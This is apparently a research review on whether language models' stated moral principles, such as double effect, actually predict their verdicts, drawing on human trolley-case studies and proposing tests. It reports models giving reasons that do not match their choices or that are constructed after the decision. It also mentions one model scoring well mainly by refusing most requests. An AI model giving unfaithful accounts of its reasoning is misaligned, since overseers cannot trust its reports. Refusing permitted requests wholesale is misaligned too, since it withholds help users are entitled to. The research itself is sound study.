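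A stage of reasoning does not commit anyone to a particular verdict, so much of this decoupling may not be inconsistency. Kasat and colleagues expected high-stage reasoning to go with breaking a rule for the sake of a principle. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem and in the dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise, but nearly all followed it in the doctor's case. A model that appeals to a patient's right to know has a high-stage reason for telling the truth, which is also what the rule requires. Two models could also both appeal to the equal worth of every person, and one could permit Dennis's act while the other forbids it. A tester needs a principle that mentions the feature in dispute to predict either verdict.

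The paper's data also make the association hard to interpret. Its main table places 14% of answers below stage 5, but a breakdown by model shows almost none there, apart from about 11% of answers from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. If nearly every answer falls into one of two neighbouring stages, stage varies too little to predict much.

In the other study, Nokhiz and colleagues used four scenarios, such as lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three theories, without naming them: deontology (an ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts, for a total of 108 answers. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to the three prompts for the same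 scenario and theory.

The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. No other combination of scenario and theory exceeded 33%, and several had no conflicts.

| Stance suggested by the prompt | Conflicting pairs of answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
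| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| All three | 19 of 108 | 18% |

These rates come from adding up the results for each scenario. The paper reports higher averages for utilitarianism (22%) and virtue ethics (about 14%), which do not match its detailed figures.

Even 18% is probably too high, since some of the conflicts look like products of the translation. In the dementia scenario, Llama wrote in one answer that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the harm of telling the truth, with attention to long-term effects. These answers differ in emphasis but are easy to combine, and the researchers conclude only that they do not completely align. In a scenario about library budgets, Llama called sending money to small branches morally justifiable and morally correct. The translation turned this into an obligation,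 which then conflicted with another answer that allowed a different use of the money. Tests of double effect also need to distinguish "permissible" from "obligatory" to avoid creating conflicts like this.

The prompts also pushed in different directions. One described the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another described telling the truth as rigid rule-following at the expense of a vulnerable person. A model that gives some weight to both duties could respond differently to each prompt without abandoning a principle. In any case, the stance came from the prompt and not from anything the models declared. The study therefore measures how steadily a model reasons when a prompt nudges it towards a theory, and a model could do badly on this and still apply its own principle reliably.

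### Same verdict, different reasons

Agreement with people is a poor substitute for consistency, though it is sometimes used as one, and a third study from 2026 helps explain why. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases and chose reasons for many of their judgments from fixed lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 88% to 89% of the cases.

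Their reasons matched less often. In the cases from everyday morality, annotators chose from ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of chosen principles from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between leading models. The gap between people and models is modest, given how often people disagree among themselves. The higher overlap between models matters more for the double-effect test, because if leading models tend to cite the same principles, one model's declaration may fit another model's verdicts almost as well as its own.

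Machidon and colleagues do not treat the chosen reasons as evidence of what caused the judgments, and they did not check whether a model's reasons in one case predicted its verdict in the next. How often a model agrees with people does not show whether its verdicts are consistent with the principle it cites.

### How old the models are

None of the models in these studies dates from 2026.

| Study | Models that gave usable results | Released |
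|---|---|---|
| Fränken and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Claude 2.1 | 2023 |
| Nunes and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Claude 2.1 | 2023 |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | 2023–2025 |
| Mittal | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2024–2025 |
| Kasat and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2024–2025 |
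| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 |
| Machidon and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models | 2025 |

The only two studies with data on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are now mainly of historical interest, and the study that reports the highest contradiction rate used models small enough to run on a single computer. Newer models might do better, but these studies give little evidence that longer reasoning alone keeps a model closer to the principles it declares. In Mittal's audit, the only reasoning model, o4-mini, scored highest, but much of that score came from refusing most requests of any kind. In the study by Kasat and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking showed the least decoupling, but GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before answering, was among the models that showed the most.

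## Principles chosen after the verdict: the evidence from people

People often reach a verdict first and look for a principle afterwards, so a declared principle can fit a set of verdicts without having produced them. A principle adopted in this way is called post hoc, and it can make a consistency score misleading in two ways.

One is a false pass. Suppose someone forbids Frank's act and permits Dennis's because the thought of pushing a man by hand repels them. Asked for a principle, they choose double effect, which also condemns Frank's act and can excuse Dennis's. They pass because the principle fits their verdicts, but it is a poor guide to their next one. Evan needs his victim's body as much as Frank does, so double effect condemns his act too, yet this person may permit it because he only pulls a lever.

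The other is a false failure, in which someone judges cases consistently but describes the basis for their verdicts poorly. Suppose someone forbids Evan's act, permits Dennis's, and draws the same line in every similar pair, but says it makes no difference whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Their stated principle conflicts with their verdicts, and a low score correctly records that conflict. But it would be a mistake to conclude that they judge cases erratically, since anyone who knew where they draw the line could predict their verdicts.

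Researchers have found signs of both problems in people, and the evidence for false failures is the more consistent.

### Verdicts that people cannot explain

Cushman and colleagues wrote the stories about Evan and Dennis partly to find out whether people can explain their own verdicts. On a website, 332 people rated the acts in 32 stories. Each participant then saw up to five pairs of stories again, side by side, and had to justify rating one act as more permissible than the other. The researchers asked only about pairs whose ratings differed in the direction they expected. They called a justification sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if the pair was meant to test a different one.

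The table shows how they classified 526 justifications. The columns add up to more than 100% because a justification could belong to several categories.

| Justification | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
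| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or reported a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

On average, participants rated the means case as less permissible in all six pairs that tested double effect. But fewer than a third of their justifications for these ratings were sufficient, compared with four fifths for pairs that contrasted acting with failing to act.

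Some of these participants may have had no steady view to explain. The average gap between means and side-effect cases was small in most pairs, so stray ratings probably produced more of the differences there, and a participant who reported clicking the wrong button may have been right. Cushman and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the three kinds of pair again, allowing for the size of the gap in ratings, and the differences in people's justifications remained. They also reasoned that genuine mistakes should be equally common whatever a pair tests, but participants added facts or reported mistakes for 9% of all the means and side-effect pairs they had judged, compared with 5% of the action and omission pairs. The researchers concluded that people sometimes invented an explanation because they could not find a real one. The first check used only 18 pairs of stories, but the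 two checks together make it unlikely that noise accounts for the whole difference.

The 17% who denied any moral difference are possible false failures. If a tester had asked them at that moment whether it matters that a harm is a means, they would presumably have said no, which would have contradicted their own ratings.

Participants could usually name physical contact as the difference between two stories, but some then rejected it as morally irrelevant. Cushman and colleagues doubt that people would consciously apply a principle and disown it minutes later. They suggest that contact affected the ratings intuitively, and that participants worked out its influence only when they had to explain themselves. People can therefore leave a factor out of their declared principles because they are unwilling to defend it, even though it affects their verdicts.

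The method cannot identify false passes, because a participant who gives a sufficient justification may have used the principle when rating the stories or only thought of it when the researchers asked. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their design is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. Even the 81% for action and omission could largely reflect principles that people worked out afterwards.

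### A cleaner pair of cases

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected verdicts from about 5,000 visitors to the same website. They began with two familiar cases, in which Denise turns a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and Frank shoves a man off a footbridge to stop a train. Of the people who read Denise's story first, 89% called her act permissible, but only 11% of those who read Frank's first said the same of his. Double effect could explain this gap, but so could physical contact or the difference between diverting a threat and creating one.

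Another pair of scenarios used a version of Thomson's loop case to remove the rival explanations. Ned needs a man's body to slow the train, while Oscar needs only the heavy object behind the man. Of the people who read about each man first, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible. Every group large enough to test showed a difference in this direction, including people with and without exposure to moral philosophy. The distinction between means and side effects therefore seems to affect some people's verdicts, although the 16-point gap is far smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank.

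When the same people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think that reading two such similar stories in a row led people to give the same answer twice. A tester who relied on these answers would wrongly conclude that almost everyone applies the no-difference view.

To find more people who distinguished the cases, the researchers wrote again to participants who had judged only one of them and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. These participants judged the other case an average of 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 forbade Ned's act and permitted Oscar's. The researchers discarded the justifications of 45 of these people because at least one of the two coders found an added assumption or no answer. Only three of the remaining 23 gave a sufficient justification.

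With so few answers, the researchers could say only that between 2% and 34% of such people would be able to justify the distinction. Recruitment was also a problem, because nobody who had permitted Ned's act or forbidden Oscar's received the second story. The opposite pattern therefore could not appear, and there is no way to tell how many of the 68 had changed their minds in 20 weeks and so would have no principle to report.

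The larger sample for Denise and Frank gave a similar result. Of 330 people who permitted her act, forbade his and gave a usable justification, 30% gave a sufficient one. The figure was 41% for people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% for the rest. Many people whose justifications were insufficient defended turning the train by counting lives and condemned the shove because killing is wrong, without explaining why the numbers mattered in only one case.

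These experiments asked people to come up with a principle unaided, which is harder than choosing one from a list. In later surveys with the three-option question quoted earlier, at least half of non-philosophers answered that harm as a means is worse. A list would therefore reduce false failures but might add false passes. Hauser and colleagues considered offering their participants a list but thought the answers would be weak evidence of conscious reasoning, since someone who picks the right principle may only be choosing one that fits the verdict.

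### Commitments and verdicts in separate tasks

The conditional test asks for a principle apart from any case, and Lombrozo (2009) did something similar in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*. In one task, 336 people, mostly undergraduates, said whether lying, assassination, torture, murder, stealing and forced sterilisation were each never permissible, permissible if they did more good than harm, or obligatory if they did more good than harm. Lombrozo scored these answers 0, 1 and 2, and used each person's average to measure how consequentialist their commitments were. In the other task, participants rated one or both of two acts, diverting a train and shoving a man in front of one, on a permissibility scale from 1 to 6. Half the participants started with each task, and an unrelated task came between the two.

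People with more consequentialist commitments rated both acts as more permissible, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.36), so commitments accounted for only about 3% to 13% of the variation in ratings. The average of all six answers predicted the ratings better than the question about murder alone, even though that question should have been the best guide to whether someone would kill one person to save five. Some participants may have thought that diverting a train is not murder, in which case their answer to that question would not predict their trolley ratings well.

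Lombrozo classed participants as consequentialist if their average was at least 0.5, the median. Most of them still rated diverting the train and shoving the man differently. Those ratings may be consistent with their principles, because someone could reach that average while answering that three of the six acts, including murder, are never permissible. The label "consequentialist", like "utilitarian" for models, therefore can't replace the particular commitments that somebody declares.

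Lombrozo found one sign that commitments partly shape verdicts. Consequentialists who saw the two cases together rated them more alike than consequentialists who saw only one, whereas the other participants gave much the same ratings either way. Lombrozo suggests that comparing cases may prompt people to apply their principles, but acknowledges two other explanations for the results. People may form their commitments by noticing how they tend to judge cases, or some trait, such as reliance on emotion, may produce both the commitments and the verdicts.

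The order of the tasks did not affect the answers. This is some evidence that participants were not choosing commitments to fit the ratings they had just given, although only one of the six questions was about killing in general.

Lombrozo also suggests that a commitment can guide verdicts without anyone consulting it. People who give up meat for moral reasons may come to find it disgusting, and then refuse it without thinking about the argument that first persuaded them. Their principle is not post hoc by the definition above, because it helped produce the disgust. So when people can't cite a principle as they make a judgment, that is weak evidence that the principle has no influence.

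### Endorsements that moved with the order of the cases

If people fit their principles to their verdicts, then changing the verdicts should change the principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) tested this on professional philosophers and two comparison groups by varying the order of the cases. In Switch, someone diverts a boxcar from five people to one, and in Push, someone shoves a man in front of the boxcar. People who read Switch first usually accepted it and then condemned Push. Those who read Push first condemned it and were then more likely to condemn Switch. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of philosophers who read Push first gave both acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first.

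At the end, participants answered the three-option question about double effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The order of a second pair of cases also mattered. These concerned moral luck, or whether chance can affect blame, as when one drunk driver kills somebody and another gets home safely. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to judge the paired cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics were only slightly less affected, at 62% and 29%.

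A consistency score could completely miss this order effect. A philosopher who judged Push worse than Switch and endorsed double effect would pass, as would one who rated the two cases alike and rejected the doctrine. But some of these philosophers would have given the opposite answers, and still passed, if they had read the cases in the other order.

The percentages also give a minimum for how common this was. A fall from 62% to 46% means that the order changed the answers of at least 16 in every 100 philosophers, and a fall from 70% to 28% means at least 42, but the others may have been unaffected. Some philosophers also endorsed a principle that their ratings did not follow. Among those who read Push first, 46% endorsed double effect but only about 27% rated the two acts differently, so at least about 19% endorsed it without applying it in their ratings.

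In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a new version with 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch. Half also read Push, and the other half read Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever that drops the man through a trap door. Drop and Push are both means cases and differ only in physical contact, like Evan's story and Frank's. The order of the cases again changed the verdicts. Participants rated Switch and Push the same 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

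This time, however, the change in verdicts did not carry over to philosophers' views on double effect. The table shows the share of each group that endorsed the doctrine. The condition on the left is the one the researchers expected to raise endorsement.

| Group | Expected to raise endorsement | Expected to lower endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 62% (Switch first) | 46% (Push first) |
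| Philosophers, 2012, order of two pairs varied | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 59% (Switch first) | 62% (Push or Drop first) |
| Non-philosophers, 2015 | 51% (Switch first) | 58% (Push or Drop first) |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 63% (saw Push) | 57% (saw Drop) |
| Non-philosophers, 2015 | 60% (saw Push) | 50% (saw Drop) |

The 2015 study's failure to reproduce the order effect is informative because its sample was large. The 95% interval for the difference among philosophers ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 in the expected one, which excludes the earlier 16-point effect for the sample as a whole. The non-philosophers moved slightly in the unexpected direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw the same reversal in 2012 and have no explanation for it.

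Unlike the original, the new experiment put unrelated dilemmas about disease and nuclear accidents before the question about double effect, left out the moral luck cases, and told half the participants to reflect before answering. Only 66 philosophers took part in conditions close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. In that group, 55% of those who saw Switch first endorsed double effect, as did 54% of those who saw Push first, but the sample was too small to rule out a 16-point difference.

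Schwitzgebel and Cushman regard the mixed results as consistent with their view that context affects which principles philosophers endorse. They are right, but a view that fits both an effect and its absence gains little support from either. The 2012 results were also less consistent than the headline figures suggest. The order of the cases changed philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about actions and omissions. For non-philosophers, it changed endorsement only of the principle about actions and omissions. The researchers had not predicted that the moral luck cases would affect endorsement of double effect, and the 70% and 28% figures depend partly on that effect. Together, the two experiments leave it uncertain whether reading order changes philosophers' opinion of the doctrine.

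The comparison of Push and Drop is better evidence for false passes, at least among non-philosophers. Under double effect, physical contact is irrelevant, so reading one case rather than the other should not affect whether someone endorses the doctrine. But 60% of the non-philosophers who read Push endorsed it, compared with 50% of those who read Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had suspected this might happen. People judge Push much worse than Switch, partly because of the contact, and double effect is a convenient way to explain a large difference in verdicts. Someone who endorsed it for that reason would pass a test based on Push and Switch but might fail one based on Drop and Switch. The difference among philosophers was in the same direction, but small enough to be due to chance.

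The same experiment produced a possible false failure. Participants rated Push morally worse than Drop, with averages of 5.3 and 4.5 on a scale where 7 is extremely bad. But when asked whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, about 60% of each group said it is the same, and more people chose "better" than "worse". Contact affected their verdicts, but few declared a principle that would explain why. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because "face-to-face" can suggest honesty or courage as well as physical force.

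### Deriving principles from cases

Many moral philosophers would deny that judging cases first and finding a principle later is a fault. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Jeremy Pierce objected that Schwitzgebel was treating the proper method of ethics as a fallacy. Pierce, a particularist, thinks philosophers should look for the principles that must underlie their judgments about cases. If he is right, a philosopher who condemns Push, accepts Switch and then adopts double effect is using the right method.

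Others recommend reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between our judgments about particular cases and the principles we believe govern them, revising either when necessary. Someone who judges Push worse than Switch can use the method by keeping both verdicts and adopting double effect, or by deciding to treat the cases alike because they cannot defend the difference. A mismatch between principles and verdicts may therefore show only that a person has not finished this process.

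Schwitzgebel replied to Pierce that a principle found after the verdict may still be true, and that a person may even defend it soundly. But he objected that factors people would themselves disown can influence what they endorse. Nobody thinks that reading the switch case before the push case makes the argument for double effect stronger. If reading order changes a philosopher's view of the doctrine, the philosopher's verdicts do not come from steady adherence to it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, similarly define rationalisation as what happens when someone favours a conclusion because of a factor that does little to justify it, such as self-interest, and that factor then biases the search for reasons.

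This reply does not depend on rejecting particularism. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, considers a stronger kind of particularist, who thinks that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Andow argues that even this philosopher should not accept that the same feature counts for or against the same act depending on which case came before it. Reflective equilibrium does not excuse such shifts either. Another encyclopedia entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, says Rawls would have people first discard judgments that are unstable over time or that they have little confidence in.

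People may not be able to tell which of their judgments are unstable. The philosopher Regina Rini suggested that the order effects might come from philosophers who had never claimed firm opinions about trolley cases, and so would not cast doubt on the judgments of those who had. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they had such opinions, and 40% reported having had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect. The order of the cases affected their verdicts no less than those of the other philosophers. A forced 15-second delay for reflection did not reduce the effect either. Rini answered that professionals may be reluctant to describe their opinions as unstable, so the question may not have identified the right people.

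Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised a different objection, that people may learn something from the first case that justifies a different verdict on the second. Schwitzgebel thinks this unlikely for philosophers who already know the trolley problem. Such learning also cannot explain why the order affected endorsement of double effect in the 2012 study, since every philosopher had read all the cases before being asked about the principle.

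Reading a single story can change what people count as a moral reason, as well as what they judge permissible overall. Andow asked 300 people whether the fact that an act would save five lives was at least one moral reason in its favour, a general claim that is hard to deny. Among those who read the switch case first, 93% agreed that this was a reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who had just read about someone pushing a bystander off a bridge. An earlier version with different wording and fewer participants found no significant effect, and Andow regards the results as a whole as mildly favourable to philosophers who rely on such judgments.

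These disputes suggest that a tester should not fail people merely because they adopted a principle after giving some verdicts. A better check is to hold the principle constant and see whether it predicts their verdicts on cases that had no part in forming it, and whether they still endorse it after changes they would agree are irrelevant. Someone who adopts double effect to condemn Push can then show that it was a discovery by judging Drop by the same principle.

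Asking a language model to declare its principles in a fresh conversation removes the influence that Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for in philosophers. The declared principle could still be post hoc, because models learn from human writing that often pairs the usual trolley verdicts with the doctrine of double effect. A model could have learned to produce both without using the doctrine to reach the verdicts.

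## Testing whether a model's declared principle guides its verdicts

A language model declares its principle in one conversation and judges cases in others, and training can shape the two kinds of answer separately. After a model has learned from human writing, its developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. An example about means and side effects in general may change what the model declares without changing its verdicts, and an example about a dilemma may do the reverse. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) similarly traces the inner lives that models describe to developers' choices of fine-tuning data.

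Some evidence suggests that the same training can move a model's stated reasons and its decisions in different directions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. A judge model sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, such as treating everyone equally. The balance of reasons ran from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). When developers trained the open model OLMo 2 13B on people's preferences between answers, its balance fell from 0.04 to −0.10, while its score for saving the larger group rose from 0.59 to 0.65 out of 1. Tülu 3 70B changed in the same way. The two shifts don't quite contradict each other, because the balance of reasons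 also covers dilemmas with equal groups, and models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group.

A similar gap appears between models' general values and their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The values the models declared correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. Yet the models closely matched people's averages on both declared values (0.91) and choices (0.99). One would expect this if models had learned what people profess separately from what people choose. However, the questionnaire and the dilemmas measure values in different ways, which may account for much of the gap, and people's own declared values correlated with their choices at only 0.41.

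*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, meaning that a model's account of itself is accurate, from grounding, meaning that the account arises from the process it describes. A consistency score measures only faithfulness. Four tests can provide evidence about grounding.

### Asking before, after and apart

The tester asks for the principle in three settings:

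- in a conversation of its own;
- at the start of a conversation that goes on to the cases;
- at the end of a conversation that began with the cases.

If the declaration is the same in all three, the model is not adjusting it to the verdicts it has just given. If the declaration changes after the cases to fit the verdicts, it is post hoc. If the verdicts change when the declaration comes first, the principle can influence them, but the effect may only reflect the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies, which led Gu and colleagues to use fresh conversations.

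In the third setting, the tester could vary the cases by pairing Dennis with Frank, who pushes the man by hand, in half the conversations and with Evan, who uses a lever, in the other half. Double effect condemns Frank and Evan for the same reason. If a model declares the doctrine more often after reading about Frank, it has probably used the doctrine to explain an objection to physical contact, as some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers seem to have done.

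Samway and colleagues ran a related experiment, in which models gave their reasons either before or after their decision, within a single reply.

| Order within the reply | Balance of reasons (−1 to 1) | Saved the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decision, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |

When models gave their reasons after deciding, the reasons were more consequentialist than when the reasons came first, even though the decisions saved the larger group less often. The researchers suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, such as those between groups of people and their social value, and then constructs a consequentialist justification. Reasons given before the decision also matched the decisions better. For example, the models that cited the number of lives most often also saved the larger group most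 often, and this relationship was generally stronger when the reasons came first.

This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it looks, because the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, so the two sets of reasons justify different choices. A cleaner comparison would use only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders. The correlations are also across models, so they can't show that a particular model's reasons led to its decision on a particular case. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

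Newer models often reason at length before answering, so asking for the verdict first does not prevent them from reasoning first. The tester has to switch the reasoning off, where the developer allows it, or read the reasoning and check whether the principle appears there before the verdict.

A model can pass this test even if its declared principle is post hoc. If training taught it to declare double effect and, separately, to give the usual verdicts, it will declare the same principle wherever the tester asks for it.

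### Predicting verdicts on new pairs

A principle that guides a model's verdicts should predict them on pairs that the model has not yet judged. A good guess based on the model's earlier verdicts should predict them too, so the test compares the two. The tester collects the declaration and the verdicts on one set of pairs, then writes a second set and works out which verdicts the declared principle predicts for it. Another model reads the first set with its verdicts, but not the declaration, and predicts the verdicts on the second set. The tester collects the first model's verdicts on the second set only after both predictions are made.

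The second set has to differ from the first in a relevant way. If every means case in the first set involves a push, the other model may attribute the first model's verdicts to the pushing, and its predictions will be wrong when the agent pulls a lever instead. Predictions based on the declaration should be right for these pairs if it describes how the first model judges. If the other model predicts better, the declaration is incomplete. A tie is hard to interpret, because the other model may have inferred the same principle from the verdicts.

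Suppose the declaration predicts 17 of 20 new pairs correctly and the other model predicts 11. Of the ten pairs that only one of them gets right, the declaration gets eight. If they were equally good predictors, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so 20 pairs are too few to show that the declaration predicts better. With 40 pairs and the same proportions, such a split would occur about 1% of the time.

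Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used this kind of comparison to test whether models know things about themselves that outsiders cannot learn. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of a reply or whether a choice would favour wealth. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more data did not close the gap.

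These results do not show that a model knows which principle it follows. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, computing the reply they would give and then reporting the relevant feature of it. A model could predict its verdict on Evan this way without any principle. The double-effect test prevents this by deriving the prediction from the declared principle. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared on a question closer to ordinary judgment. Asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

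*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. A tester should therefore use several outside models, including at least one that closely resembles the model under test.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models could predict their own choices in ethical dilemmas without special training. They had each model reason through a dilemma ten times to estimate how often it chose each action. They then asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning and, separately, to answer the dilemma immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it could anticipate the choices it would reach by reasoning. Models also predicted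 themselves better than other models predicted them, but that comparison combined the dilemmas with tasks such as guessing a word from clues. The researchers had not trained the other models on the target model's past answers, so those models were weaker predictors than the double-effect test needs.

Averages can hide serious failures. Mayne and colleagues found that all five predicting models predicted wrongly after reading some explanations, from 5.8% of those given by Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% of those given by Qwen 3 0.6B. One such explanation was GPT-5.2's appeal to a principle against active measures in the dilemma about four men and four women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation there and also failed to follow it.

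The tester can also ask the model to write the new case. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text to change their own answer to a question about it, then checks whether the answer changes. Larger models succeeded more often (correlation 0.87). To apply this to double effect, the tester would ask a model that forbids Evan's act for the smallest change to the story that would make it permit the act. A model that follows strict double effect should make the man's body unnecessary. If it instead replaces the lever with something else or removes the man's family from the story, the edit points to a different basis for its verdict.

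### Changing the principle by instruction

If a principle guides a model's verdicts, replacing it should change them. The tester first collects verdicts without any instruction, then tells the model to judge by strict double effect in some conversations and by the no-difference view in others. The test needs two controls. The tester must ask the model what each principle implies for each case, because a model that cannot work this out will fail for reasons unrelated to its own views. The tester must also tell the model to use a principle that nobody holds, such as that harm is easier to justify on weekdays, to measure how readily it follows any rule at all.

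Suppose a model declares strict double effect, and a tester then tells it which principle to use. If its verdicts stay the same under strict double effect but change under the no-difference view, the results are consistent with the model already applying its declared principle. If telling it to use strict double effect changes its verdicts, it was not fully applying that principle before. If no instruction changes them, something else determines the verdicts, such as a trained reluctance to approve of any killing.

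A study by Huang, Qin and colleagues gives some idea of how far instructions can change a model's choices. When four models were told to pick which of four actions best reflected a given value, they chose the intended one 88.7% of the time on average. When told instead to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they did slightly worse. Gemini's score fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and by 6.6 points for the value of achievement. The researchers call this resistance to role-play. The drop is small, and some of it may be reasonable, since a person who cares strongly about achievement does not pursue it in every situation. But testers should look for this kind of drop, because it separates understanding a principle from judging by it.

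Holding a model to one theory can also make its judgments worse by other standards. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had six OpenAI models reason in steps about 100 moral scenarios. The models' answers matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any ethical framework, and 53.4% when they had to use a single one. Because the labels came from the benchmarks, not the theory, the experiment doesn't show whether the verdicts followed the assigned framework.

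The same researchers found that three models, left to themselves, switched their leading framework between 55% and 58% of consecutive reasoning steps. If a model normally combines several frameworks, its declared principle may be only one of several influences on its verdicts. The switches look fairly small, though. A judge model divided 100 points among five frameworks at each step, and the most common leading framework averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each framework 20. The researchers also told the models to consider multiple perspectives in one of the four steps.

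*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a variant in which a model makes the smallest edits to its own explanation that would support a different answer, then answers again in a new session with the edited explanation as the supporting text. If the answer flips as intended, the study counts the original explanation as faithful. A tester could likewise have a model edit its declared principle from double effect to the no-difference view, then present the cases with the edited declaration.

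This scoring is too generous. A flip shows that the model relies on a text in its prompt, and a model that obeyed every instruction would always pass. It doesn't show whether the principle has any influence when the prompt omits it, as in most cases a model judges. The opposite result is more informative. Many of the models in Mahajan and colleagues' study followed their own stated rankings less often when the prompt included them, which would be surprising if the rankings had been guiding their choices.

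### Training in a known rule

The fourth test trains a known rule into the model so that the tester can compare the model's declared principle with it. The earlier tests don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows which rule really produced the verdicts. The tester writes many dilemmas, labels each with the verdict the rule requires, and fine-tunes the model on them without stating the rule. The tester then uses new pairs of dilemmas to check whether the model has learned it. Finally, the tester asks the model for its principle in a fresh conversation and compares the answer with the rule.

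Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the preferences that guide their choices. They invented 100 characters, each with a random set of weights for five features of a product. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo and might care a lot about ceiling height but dislike natural light. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without mentioning the weights. The weights the models then used in their own choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. When the models were asked how heavily they weighed each feature, their answers correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not relying on common sense.

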